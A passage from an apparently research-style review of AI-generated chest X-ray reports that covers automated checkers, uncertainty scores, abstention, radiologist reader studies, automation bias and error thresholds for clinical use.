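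Software can also check the text against the list of findings. In *STRIVE* (Maeng, Kang and Suk, 2026), several components first determine each finding's presence, severity, location and change since the last examination. A language model then writes the report, and a validation step adds missing findings and corrects statements that disagree with those determinations. This step raised CheXbert F1 only from 0.615 to 0.620, but raised a score for describing changes in the right direction from 0.338 to 0.394. Because the step checks the report against the system's own determinations, if the system has wrongly ruled out an effusion, a report with the same error will pass.

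### Checking a finished report against the image

*SICAR at RRG2024* (Udomlapsakul, Pengpun and colleagues, 2024) describes SafetyNet, an early system of the other kind, which was used to correct missed findings. It checked each X-ray with X-Raydar, a separate classifier trained on 1.8 million chest X-rays. If X-Raydar detected an enlarged heart and the draft report described one as absent, the language model Llama 3 70B rewrote the sentence. RadGraph-F1 rose from 23.1 to 24.6 on a 100-point scale. The paper does not show how many false findings the corrections introduced.

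RAD-LINTER flags possible errors for a person to review instead of rewriting them. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, use an image classifier that scores nine findings from 0 to 1. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the report together with these scores and applies the following rules:

| The report | Score of 0.6 or more | Score of 0.2 or less |
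|---|---|---|
| States the finding | No flag | Contradiction |
| Is uncertain about it | Hedging | No flag |
| Denies it or does not mention it | Omission | No flag |

Scores between 0.2 and 0.6 never cause a flag. The "omission" category matches the broad sense of the word, since it includes denials. "Contradiction" corresponds to a possible unsupported assertion.

The researchers built their test from real OpenI reports and real classifier scores, but paired each report with scores from other patients. Each group of four pairs combined two reports with two sets of scores, so every report and every set of scores appeared once in a consistent pair and once in an inconsistent one. The errors were therefore artificial, and radiologists, not models, wrote the reports.

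RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the 524 pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and negations. The two were about equal on omissions, at 97.4% and 98.2%. The language model's advantage came from other cases, such as uncertain wording, where the keyword program was right only 64.7% of the time. Accuracy was 50% when either the scores or the report was withheld, as the design guarantees.

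That design was a response to an earlier test in which the researchers inserted errors into the text. A model that received only the report reached an F1 of 90.5 on that test, so the inserted errors must have left clues in the wording. The same problem could affect other checkers trained on artificial errors. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) describes one trained on more than 27 million examples, made partly by changing the names and locations of findings in real reports. A checker may learn to recognize such edits but not the mistakes that report generators make.

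In the test behind the 98.5% figure, the correct answer depends on the classifier's score, even if that score is wrong about the patient. The figure therefore does not measure the share of report errors that RAD-LINTER finds. The classifier's training data also included OpenI. About three-quarters of the test groups concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis, and none concerned pneumothorax.

In practice, the classifier's mistakes would matter more than the language model's. Suppose 1,000 drafts deny an effusion and 50 of them are wrong. The classifier gives a high score to 80% of films with an effusion and 4% of those without. Even if the language model reads every draft perfectly, the tool will flag 40 of the 50 omissions, miss the other ten, and flag 38 correct reports.

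### Disagreement between sampled reports

A checker can also work without a second image model by comparing a draft with other reports that the same model generates for the film. Consensus selection uses these comparisons to choose a report, but they can also show which sentences are doubtful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, generated ten extra reports for each film at temperature 1. The uncertainty of a sentence s is

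U(s) = (1/T) ∑ₜ (1 − |V(s) ∩ V(rₜ)| / |V(s)|)

Here T is the number of extra reports, and V is the set of medical terms that RadGraph extracts from a text. RadGraph labels each term as anatomy or as a present, absent or uncertain observation. The score is the share of the sentence's terms that an extra report lacks, averaged over all T reports.

Suppose the draft reads "small left pleural effusion", which has four terms. Five of the ten extra reports contain all four. The other five read "no pleural effusion" and share only "pleural", because they label the effusion as absent. These five each lack three of the four terms, so the uncertainty, averaged over all ten reports, is 0.375.

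In reports generated by RaDialog, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time, while the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. High uncertainty is therefore better evidence that a sentence is wrong than low uncertainty is that it is right. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because RadGraph measured both the uncertainty and the accuracy.

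Wang and colleagues also scored the uncertainty of whole reports by their average GREEN disagreement with the samples. The correlation between this score and the report's accuracy was −0.53 when accuracy was also measured with GREEN, but only −0.28 with RadGraph-F1. Among patients with a pneumothorax, the correlation with GREEN was −0.08, so the score barely predicted the quality of those reports. The researchers suggest this is because pneumothorax was rare in the training data.

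The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten samples include the same false statement about edema, that statement gets an uncertainty of 0, the same as a true statement found in all ten.

Omissions are even harder to detect. If the draft says "no pleural effusion" and some samples report one, that sentence gets a higher uncertainty score. But if the draft does not mention the pleura, it has no sentence to flag, even if most samples describe an effusion. The score for the whole report can reflect this omission because GREEN counts missing findings. If no sample mentions the effusion, neither score can reveal it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sentence score covers the accuracy of what a report states but not its completeness.

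### Errors that a generator and its checker share

A checker that makes few errors overall may still make them on the same films as the report generator. Suppose the generator and the checker each miss 20 of 100 effusions. If their errors are unrelated, the checker will catch about 16 of the generator's 20 omissions. But if both tend to miss faint effusions, the checker might miss 14 of those 20 and only six of the other 80. Its overall accuracy would be the same, but it would catch six omissions instead of 16. Developers should measure a checker on the films that the generator got wrong.

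Some of the cases published by Seibold and colleagues show this kind of overlap. On one film, CheXTR omitted residual pneumothoraces, and CheXOne, a separately developed report generator, also reported that there were none. On a second film, both systems reported an effusion that was not in the reference, and on a third, both reported edema that the radiologist had ruled out. In each case, checking one system against the other would have appeared to confirm the error. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate mistakes, so the cases do not show how often both systems make the same error.

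A checker is more likely to make the same errors as the model if they share an image encoder. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that MedGemma 1.5's encoder captured childhood pneumonia poorly, so a checker that relied on it would probably miss many of the same cases as the model. A separate encoder only partly helps if both systems learned from the same reports, because both may ignore findings that the radiologists seldom mentioned.

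The same concern applies when a language model judges reports. To avoid circular evaluation, *HalluCXR* used GPT-5.1 as a second judge only for other models' reports. GPT-5.1's own reports received only a keyword check, which missed more errors, so the study may have underestimated how severe GPT-5.1's errors were.

### What withholding text costs

When a checker finds a doubtful statement, the software can remove it, or withhold the whole report and leave the radiologist to write one. Researchers call this abstention. Coverage, the share of cases in which the system still provides an answer, falls as the standard becomes stricter.

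For individual findings, raising CheXTR's threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 increases precision from 0.439 to 0.516 but reduces recall from 0.540 to 0.459. For every 100 findings in the reference reports, the stricter setting removes about 26 statements that do not match the reference and eight that do. Removing a doubtful sentence can therefore turn a possible false finding into an omission. Removing a doubtful "no pneumothorax" can instead leave the doctor's question unanswered.

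When Wang and colleagues withheld the most uncertain 20% of whole reports, the average GREEN score of the rest rose by 10% with RaDialog and by 9.2% with another model. The radiologist would have to write one report in five from scratch, and the others would be only modestly better on average. The withheld reports may also cover many of the abnormal films, since normal reports resemble each other more closely and so appear more certain.

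The meaning of a promised error rate depends on the denominator. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish the risk averaged over all cases from the risk per released case. Suppose a system releases 500 of 1,000 drafts and 25 of them contain a serious error. The risk is 2.5% over all cases and 5% per released report. A system that releases only 100 drafts, 20 of them with serious errors, has a lower risk over all cases, 2%, but 20% of its released reports contain a serious error. Bai and Jin's method can control either measure if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. However, it controls only the error the developer has defined, such as a mismatch in CheXbert labels.

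Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, show how much the definition of an acceptable report matters. Radiologists compared 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 examinations, with the images and judged only 39.4% to be free of clinically relevant errors. Even a perfect checker that examined one draft per patient would therefore have withheld about three in five. CheXbert F1, which earlier systems had used to define an acceptable report, did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgments (−0.13), whereas GREEN did (0.70).

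The study also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate reports instead of withholding one. The software uses past cases to choose the size of the set, so that at least one report should be acceptable in a target 70% of cases. When the researchers set up the methods with CheXbert F1 and tested them against the radiologists' judgments, one method exceeded the target but returned an average of 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten candidates. Another returned about five but reached only 67% to 68%. With either method, the radiologist would still have to work out which report was acceptable.

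These results come from one model and one dataset, and the 97 examinations were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample. The radiologists also judged 30 of the 97 original human reports unacceptable, so a checker that applied their standard perfectly would have withheld those as well.

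## What radiologists catch when they review generated drafts

In most planned uses, the radiologist who signs a generated report is the last to check it. The patient's doctor acts on the signed version, so the errors that matter most are those the radiologist misses. Studies so far show that drafts save time and that signed reports are about as accurate as before, or somewhat more accurate. None counted how many omissions and how many unsupported assertions the radiologists corrected.

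### Why an omission may be harder to catch

If a draft includes a "small left pleural effusion" that isn't on the film, the radiologist knows where to look and may be able to rule it out with a glance at the base of the left lung. But if the draft omits a small nodule behind the heart, nothing in the text directs the radiologist there, so they will find it only by searching the whole film, as they would without a draft.

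A false denial such as "no pneumothorax" falls somewhere in between, because it names a place to check but also discourages looking.

If omissions are harder to catch than unsupported findings, they will make up a larger share of the errors that remain after review. CheXagent-2's drafts, for example, averaged 1.45 missed and 0.63 unsupported significant findings per report on MIMIC-CXR. If, hypothetically, radiologists corrected 60% of the missed findings and 90% of the unsupported ones, the signed reports would average 0.58 missed and 0.06 unsupported findings. The ratio of missed to unsupported findings would rise from about two to one in the drafts to about nine to one in the signed reports.

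There are reasons to doubt this account. Radiologists are supposed to search the film anyway, and they do not need a prompt to notice a large effusion. An unsupported finding can also affect how they interpret an ambiguous shadow, since faint haziness may look more like edema to someone who has just read "mild pulmonary edema". *ReXErr* (2024), which describes a method for inserting realistic errors into reports, states in its introduction that false findings and omissions both often go unnoticed, while references to nonexistent earlier studies are easier to detect. The paper does not test this claim experimentally.

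### A reader study with 758 films

HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025) describes a study led by Mass General Brigham and published in *Radiology*. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays from a public collection in two sessions, one without help and one with generated draft reports. The drafts cut the average reading time by 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per X-ray.

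The radiologists also missed fewer findings with the drafts. On a subset of 258 films, their sensitivity (the share of real findings they reported) rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions and from 84.3% to 90.8% for widening of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest between the lungs.

The five radiologists also differed less from one another. Specificity here is the share of films without an abnormality that a radiologist read as not having one.

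| Lowest and highest of the five radiologists | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.2% to 80.7% | 71.1% to 80.8% |
| Specificity | 84.9% to 93.4% | 85.2% to 87.3% |

The radiologist with the lowest sensitivity improved by about 17 points or more with the drafts. But the one with the highest specificity went from giving false alarms on 6.6% of normal films when working alone to at least 12.7% with the drafts. The drafts may have pulled all five radiologists toward the same answers, which helped the weakest reader and harmed the most cautious one. Some of the narrowing between readers could also be due to chance, because a reader with an extreme result in one session tends to be closer to average in the next.

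This type of study measures accuracy better than live use does, because the same people read the same films both ways. However, the radiologists may have remembered some films from one session to the next, which would make the second session faster. They were also working on old films with no patient waiting, so the study cannot show how they would review drafts during a busy shift.

AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* identifies the model as AIRead, the Soombit.ai product that was graded highest in the Seoul study. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that the corresponding author disclosed employment with the developer.

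### Live use at Northwestern

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of generated drafts in routine care at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. Between November 2023 and April 2024, some of its radiologists could select a template containing a generated draft and edit it. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays read with drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had read before they started using them. About 82% were chest X-rays.

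Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%, though the true average saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. There was no evidence that the saving differed between chest films and other X-rays. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a department-wide speedup is unlikely to explain the saving.

To assess accuracy, other radiologists graded 800 signed reports, including 200 chest reports written with drafts and 200 written without them. The graders did not know which reports had been written with drafts, and they were instructed to interpret the images themselves before judging the report. This order is important because a grader who starts from the finished report has the same difficulty noticing omissions as a radiologist who starts from a draft.

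The graders found no difference in accuracy between reports written with and without drafts. They also recorded why they disagreed with a report, and found no difference in omissions or extraneous content. This is the closest published result to a correction rate by type of error, and it is reassuring, but a moderate increase in omissions could have gone undetected. If 10% of the 200 chest reports written without drafts had an omission, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about six percentage points, so a rise to 15% could easily be missed.

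Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections radiologists attach to reports they have already signed. They found 17 for reports written with drafts and 16 for reports written without them, but addenda cover only errors that someone later noticed.

The study was not randomized. According to Huang and colleagues' supplement, the draft was almost always ready when the radiologist opened the examination, and radiologists selected the template themselves. They may have selected it more often when the draft looked right, which would make the drafts seem safer and faster than if everyone had to use them. Huang and colleagues name no funder. Eight of the 14 authors reported patents or patent applications.

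The model was also very small by current standards, with about 211 million parameters. Better drafts would leave radiologists with fewer errors to correct, but might lead them to check less carefully.

### What the Northwestern edits and pneumothorax cases show

For the typical chest film, the radiologists added, deleted or replaced about 31 words for every 100 in the draft, so they did not simply sign the drafts unread. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many medical errors they fixed. The software wrote all the chest drafts in the style of one standard radiologist, so many of the edits probably changed only the wording.

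In a separate analysis, the researchers used the drafts to search for unexpected pneumothoraces in 97,651 X-rays. The system ran in the background without alerting anyone. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met its criteria and radiologists had reported to the treating team. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, but the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. Subtle cases like these are also the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss.

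Those nine cases do not show that radiologists correct drafts that wrongly report no pneumothorax, because only some of the radiologists had access to the drafts. The list of 33 also came from signed reports, so it would omit any case in which the radiologist accepted a draft's statement that there was no pneumothorax.

The flags could still have helped patients. They were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, compared with 24.5 minutes for the radiologists' notifications. In one case, a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the emergency department sent the patient home. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, when a senior radiologist reviewed the film and found the pneumothorax.

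### First Read and other recent results

The most favorable accuracy figures come from Aidoc, which develops First Read, an investigational system that drafts X-ray and CT reports. Imaging Technology News published the company's announcement of 30 November 2026 as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Subspecialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 examinations without knowing which reports had involved First Read, and rated them on a scale adapted from RADPEER.

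| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |

For every 1,000 examinations, the system was associated with 15 fewer significant discrepancies on chest X-ray and 20 fewer on CT, which Aidoc presents as relative reductions of 31% and 45%. The chest X-ray reduction is large enough to matter to patients if the drafts caused it.

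Blinding the reviewers prevents them from favoring one group of reports, but it does not make the groups comparable. If the radiologists who used First Read were more experienced or had easier films, the discrepancy rates would differ even if the drafts had no effect. Random assignment would prevent such differences from biasing the comparison. Aidoc describes the study as preliminary. The discrepancy rates also combine missed and false findings.

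*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study that randomly assigned 20 radiologists. Junior radiologists who edited drafts from the Janus-Pro-CXR system received an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others. Senior radiologists reviewed the reports before release, which gave the hospital another chance to catch errors. With so few radiologists, differences in skill could still explain part of the result.

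Other companies and hospitals have mainly reported time savings. In an interview with Hall (2026) in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, put the efficiency gain at about 31% for X-rays and 20% for CT, based on eight million reports. At Northwestern, the gain was larger for CT. Carey, in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, reports a gain of almost 25% across 52,230 CT examinations, compared with 15.5% for X-rays. Results for one type of scan therefore don't reliably predict results for the other, even within one hospital system.

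### Drafts that contain deliberate errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Anchoring is a related effect in which a person's judgment shifts toward the first answer they see. Researchers can test for both by deliberately showing radiologists incorrect output.

Huang and colleagues note that most research on computer assistance with X-rays has used classifiers, which give separate labels or scores instead of a report. The results may not apply to drafts. A draft appears to cover the whole film, so it may give radiologists a stronger impression that the search is finished than a label such as "pneumothorax: 12%", which covers only one finding.

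*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) used full drafts with deliberate errors, but for chest CT. One qualified radiologist and two trainees reported 20 scans. For each scan, some readers received a generated draft and the others received an ordinary normal template. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and inserted one to three errors, such as false or missing findings, into half of the drafts. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

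With drafts, median reporting time fell by 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds, although one of the three readers was slower on average. Signed reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with drafts (about eight in 30 reports) and 0.38 with templates (about 11 in 29), a difference that was not statistically significant.

The result is mildly encouraging, since obvious automation bias would have moved the numbers the other way. But only about 15 readings involved a draft with inserted errors, too few to rule out a serious problem. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the inserted errors remained after review, or whether the readers corrected false findings more often than missing ones. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

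The way the software displayed drafts affects what the experiment can show about omissions. It highlighted all text about abnormal findings, whether or not it was correct, so false findings stood out. When a draft omitted a finding, the template's normal sentence probably stayed in place without highlighting. A hospital that copied this display might make unsupported assertions easier to catch but not omissions.

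The choice of comparison also matters. A normal template denies every abnormality on its list, so radiologists who use one already have to replace false denials, but they know the template has nothing to do with the patient. In a generated draft, "No pleural effusion" is usually based on the film and often correct, so a radiologist who has read hundreds of correct denials has some reason to believe the next one. Three readers with 20 scans would not have had time to develop that trust.

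### Why similar final error rates are not enough

The correction rate is the share of errors in the drafts that radiologists fix. Comparing signed reports written with and without drafts does not measure this rate. The two groups of reports can have equal error rates even when radiologists fix few of the errors in the drafts.

Sharma and colleagues found at least one omission in 12.7% of unedited MAIRA-X drafts and in 8.0% of the radiologists' original reports. Suppose radiologists edited 1,000 such drafts and 80 of the signed reports contained an omission, the same share as in the original reports. They could have fully corrected as few as 47 of the 127 drafts with omissions, or 37%. For sentence errors, which affected 12.3% of drafts and 11.0% of original reports, the minimum would be only 11%. The true correction rates could be higher, since radiologists might also introduce errors of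 their own. But a study could find no difference between edited drafts and original reports even if radiologists left most of the drafts' errors in place.

To measure correction rates, researchers need the draft, the signed report and a reading of the film by someone who has seen neither. Northwestern stores both the drafts and the signed reports, and its graders read the films before judging the reports. For each omission the graders found, researchers could therefore check whether the draft had omitted the same finding. Planting errors of known types is more efficient, because researchers decide how many of each to include, but the planted errors have to resemble those that models make.

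Routine monitoring can help find omissions that radiologists left uncorrected, but only if it includes cases where the radiologist's report agrees with the software's output. In Hall's interview, Kottler describes using language models to compare the two, after which a radiologist reviews samples of both the agreements and the disagreements. The agreements need review because if a draft leaves out a nodule and the radiologist signs it unchanged, the two texts match.

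### Reading the film before the draft

Radiologists can limit anchoring by interpreting the film before they open the draft. An omission in the draft then does less harm, because the radiologist has already searched for abnormalities. The draft can still help by mentioning something the radiologist missed. A radiologist may still anchor on the draft and abandon a correct opinion that conflicts with the draft, but can at least see the conflict.

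At Northwestern, radiologists had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently and amended the draft as needed. The attestation made them responsible for the report but did not ensure that they read the images before the draft. Software could enforce that order by hiding the draft until the radiologist has recorded the main findings, although recording them would take time.

The order also affects how much time a draft can save. If an unaided reading takes 34 seconds, 20 to search the film and 14 to dictate the report, a radiologist who searches first and then spends six seconds checking and correcting the draft needs 26 seconds, about 24% less. To finish in 20 seconds, roughly the average with drafts in the Mass General Brigham study, the radiologist would have to spend no time on the draft or less time searching. The split between searching and dictating is invented, and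 a draft might speed up the search without making it less thorough. Still, a 42% saving is harder to reconcile with a full independent search than the 15.5% at Northwestern, which could come entirely from dictation.

A study of classifier output suggests that some of the time saved may come from X-rays in which the software detects no abnormality. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* measured how long 11 radiologists took to read 18,680 chest X-rays in 2021, with the software's results visible for two months and hidden for two. When the software detected no abnormality, showing its result cut the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it detected one, the average hardly changed (18.4 and 18.6 seconds).

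The radiologists therefore saved time only on films where the software had found nothing, the same films where it could have missed the only abnormality. Shorter readings may be reasonable if the software is usually right, but the timings do not show whether the radiologists missed more. If generated drafts save time in the same way, requiring radiologists to search every film fully before reading the draft would remove some of that saving. None of these studies compared reading the film first with reading the draft first using the same drafts, so it is unknown how much of the saving would be lost.

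## How reliable a system must be for clinical use

How reliable a report generator must be depends on who checks its reports before a doctor acts on them, because that check affects how much harm an error does. A hospital can use generated text as a draft that a radiologist always reviews, as a preliminary report that doctors act on before that review, or as the final report on X-rays that the software classifies as normal. A model good enough for drafting may be far too unreliable to replace the radiologist.

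### Error limits for different uses

Let d be the share of generated reports with a serious error, c the share of those errors that a radiologist corrects, and t the share of corrections that arrive before the doctor acts. The share of patients whose doctor acts on a serious error is then

h = d(1 − ct)

Suppose a hospital wants h to be at most 1 in 1,000, and its radiologists correct 90% of serious errors.

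| Use | c | t | Highest acceptable d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, always reviewed first | 0.9 | 1 | 1% |
| Preliminary report, half of corrections arrive too late | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18% |
| Final report, no radiologist | 0 | – | 0.1% |

The limit for drafts depends heavily on c, which no study has measured. If radiologists corrected only half of the serious errors, the limit would fall from 1% to 0.2%. The formula also leaves out errors that radiologists introduce and errors that a good draft helps them avoid.

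Many emergency departments already act on readings that no radiologist has checked. In *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, emergency physicians read 16,111 films, and radiologists later disagreed with 1,044 of the readings. For chest films, they disagreed with 616 of 7,261, or 8.5%. In two-thirds of all the disagreements, the emergency physician had not recognized an abnormality, and in a quarter, the physician had reported a finding that the radiologist thought was absent. Most of the disagreements had no consequences, but in about 20 cases, or roughly one in 800 films, the patient had to come back or was at serious risk.

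A preliminary report in such a department should therefore improve on what the emergency physician would do alone, which is a lower standard than matching a radiologist. False findings still matter, since a doctor who believes a false report of pneumothorax might insert an unnecessary chest drain.

### The chance of a complete report

Reports are complete less often than a system's recall for single findings suggests. If a system has recall r for each finding and its misses are independent, its report on a film with m findings is complete with probability rᵐ. At a recall of 0.90, reports are complete 73% of the time for films with three findings and 59% of the time for films with five. For 99% of reports on films with three findings to be complete, recall must be about 0.997.

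Current models are far from this level of reliability. CheXagent-2 conveyed about half of the significant findings on MIMIC-CXR, where a typical report has about three. If the model missed each finding independently, only about one report in eight would include all of them.

Misses are probably not independent, because a poor image or an unusual patient makes every finding harder to detect. Suppose recall is 0.98 on 80% of films and 0.58 on the other 20%, for an average of 0.90. Compared with independent misses at the same average recall, the share of complete three-finding reports rises from 73% to 79%, because the misses are concentrated on fewer films. But the share of reports that miss all three findings also rises, from 0.1% to 1.5%. A hospital that measured only the share of complete reports would see an improvement and overlook the increase in almost useless reports.

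Misses can also be spread more evenly across reports than chance would produce, for example if a model tends to mention one abnormality and then stop. If no report ever missed more than one finding, only 70% of three-finding reports would be complete at a recall of 0.90. How misses are distributed matters less when the target is very strict. For 99% of these reports to be complete, recall must be 0.990 if all misses fall on the same films and 0.997 if they never coincide, so a recall of 0.95 is too low in either case and for any pattern in between.

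### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A developer needs about 3,000 test cases with no serious errors to show with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If there is one serious error, the developer needs about 4,700 cases in total, and with two, about 6,300.

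A system must also be considerably better than the limit to be likely to pass. One with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

Testing for rare findings requires much larger collections of films. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of pneumothoraces, a developer must test it on 299 films with a pneumothorax and find no misses. If one film in 100 shows a pneumothorax, the developer must collect about 30,000 consecutive films or search the archive for positive cases. The Seoul study had nine cases, so even a model that caught all nine could have a true miss rate as high as 28%.

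These calculations assume that the test films resemble those in clinical use and that each has a known correct answer. It is hard to establish that answer from a single radiologist's report, because radiologists make errors far more often than once in 1,000 films. A test at this level needs several readers, CT scans or patient follow-up. Updating the model can also make earlier evidence out of date.

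### Why errors need weights and limits

In a tension pneumothorax, air trapped in the chest builds up pressure and can stop the heart from filling, so the patient may die within minutes unless someone releases the air. An old, healed rib fracture in an adult usually needs no treatment.

Suppose two systems each miss ten of 100 findings, so both have a recall of 90%. One misses ten old rib fractures, and the other misses eight old rib fractures and two tension pneumothoraces. If a tension pneumothorax has a weight of 500 and an old rib fracture a weight of 1, the missed findings have a total weight of 10 for the first system and 1,008 for the second.

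Weights improve the comparison but do not determine which errors are acceptable. If a missed tension pneumothorax counts 500 times as much as a missed old fracture, a developer could offset one missed tension pneumothorax by finding 500 more old fractures, which doctors would not accept. The right weight can also depend on the patient, because a healing rib fracture in an infant may be evidence of abuse.

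Clinical studies often grade errors by their consequences. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* describes a review of 993 CT and MRI examinations in which consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the residents' reports. In 5.6% of the reports, the discrepancy would change the patient's treatment, and 1.8% had a major discrepancy. Residents could therefore appear about eight times as reliable if a hospital quoted the rate of major discrepancies rather than the rate of all disagreements.

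A better requirement would set separate minimums for recall and precision on each finding, and good results on other findings could not make up for low recall on a critical one. A hospital might require at least 99% recall for tension pneumothorax and accept 80% for old fractures. The lower end of the confidence interval should meet the minimum, because a system can get a perfect score on a small test by luck. Statements that a finding is absent, such as "no pneumothorax", need their own minimums because doctors act on them too.

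Precision depends on how common the finding is. Suppose a system detects 95% of pneumothoraces and falsely reports one on 5% of films without one. Its positive reports would be correct 89% of the time in a test set where 30% of films show a pneumothorax, but only 16% of the time on a ward where 1% do. A hospital should therefore calculate precision for its own mix of patients before it adopts a limit from a published test.

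### How often radiologists make errors

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts radiologists' day-to-day error rate at 3% to 5% of examinations, but the rate in retrospective studies averages about 30%. Much of the difference comes from the choice of cases. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites an error rate of 33% on abnormal films, compared with about 4% in ordinary practice, where many films are normal. If one film in eight were abnormal and radiologists erred only on those, a 33% error rate on abnormal films would be about 4% across all films.

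Several of the studies Brady collects concern chest X-rays. Radiologists missed 19% of one group of lung cancers that were visible on the film. The missed tumors had a median diameter of 16 millimeters, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days. In another study, a review of earlier films of patients with lung cancer, radiologists had not reported 40% of the visible tumors. On emergency films of all kinds, two readers had a major disagreement in 5% to 9% of cases, which implies an error rate of about 3% to 6% for each reader.

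Brady distinguishes an error, where the radiologist should have reached the correct answer, from a discrepancy, where competent radiologists can reasonably differ. A reviewer who knows the patient has cancer will find the tumor on the old film more easily than the original reader. Some of the higher error rates therefore exaggerate how often radiologists were at fault.

Radiologists' errors are also mostly omissions. According to Brady, 60% to 80% are failures to notice an abnormality, and the rest are misinterpretations. In a review of 1,269 errors at a US Army hospital, 22% occurred because the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others.

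Comparisons between models and radiologists are fairer when both sets of reports go through the same review. *CXR-LLaVA* describes a test on 150 films from the Indiana collection, in which radiologists judged 12% of the original reports and 22% of the model's reports unacceptable. The paper defines "successful autonomous reporting" as a report that needs at most minor revision. The model met this standard in 72.7% of cases and the original radiologists in 84.0%. A hospital that released such a model's reports without review would need a much stricter definition, because more than a quarter of the reports would need major changes or replacement. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* cites another evaluation that found 0.29 clinically significant errors per generated report and 0.10 per original report. Both results are for older models.

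### Whether matching radiologists is enough

The case for accepting software that only matches radiologists' performance rests on how long patients wait for reports. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had gone unreported for more than 30 days. Software that made as many errors as a radiologist but reported the same day would help those patients, and requiring fewer errors could prolong their wait.

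Many clinicians want software to perform better than people. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed staff in a Danish radiology department after a program for grading knee arthritis misclassified its first patient. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from software. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted screening software to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of software that supports a specialist's decisions. The higher figure is surprising because a specialist can overrule decision-support software, but respondents may see little point in a tool that is no better than its user.

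Patients disagree on this as well. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* forgave a radiologist's missed cancer more readily than a computer's. Two of them pointed out that a computer's errors can be systematic. But when *The acceptability to patients with macular disease* asked patients to rank ways of deciding on eye treatment, the error rate and the presence of a second check mattered much more to them than whether a person or a computer made the decision.

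Systematic errors are the strongest argument for a stricter standard. If 100 radiologists each miss 5% of nodules, they will tend to miss different ones, and a colleague who reads the patient's next film may catch the miss. If 100 hospitals use the same model, it may miss the same kind of nodule at all of them, and again on the patient's next film. The total number of misses could be the same at first, but fewer would be caught later. A fault that appears after a change of X-ray equipment could also affect thousands of patients before anyone notices. However, a developer who finds a systematic fault can correct it everywhere, which nobody can do for 100 radiologists.

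A model can match radiologists on average and still make more dangerous errors, for example by detecting more enlarged hearts but missing more pneumothoraces. If no radiologist reviews its reports, it should at least match radiologists on each critical finding. Matching radiologists is the wrong test for drafts that a radiologist will review, because even a less accurate model can help if it catches findings the radiologist misses. A model that is more accurate than the radiologist can also do harm if the radiologist stops searching the image.

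### Authorized products in December 2026

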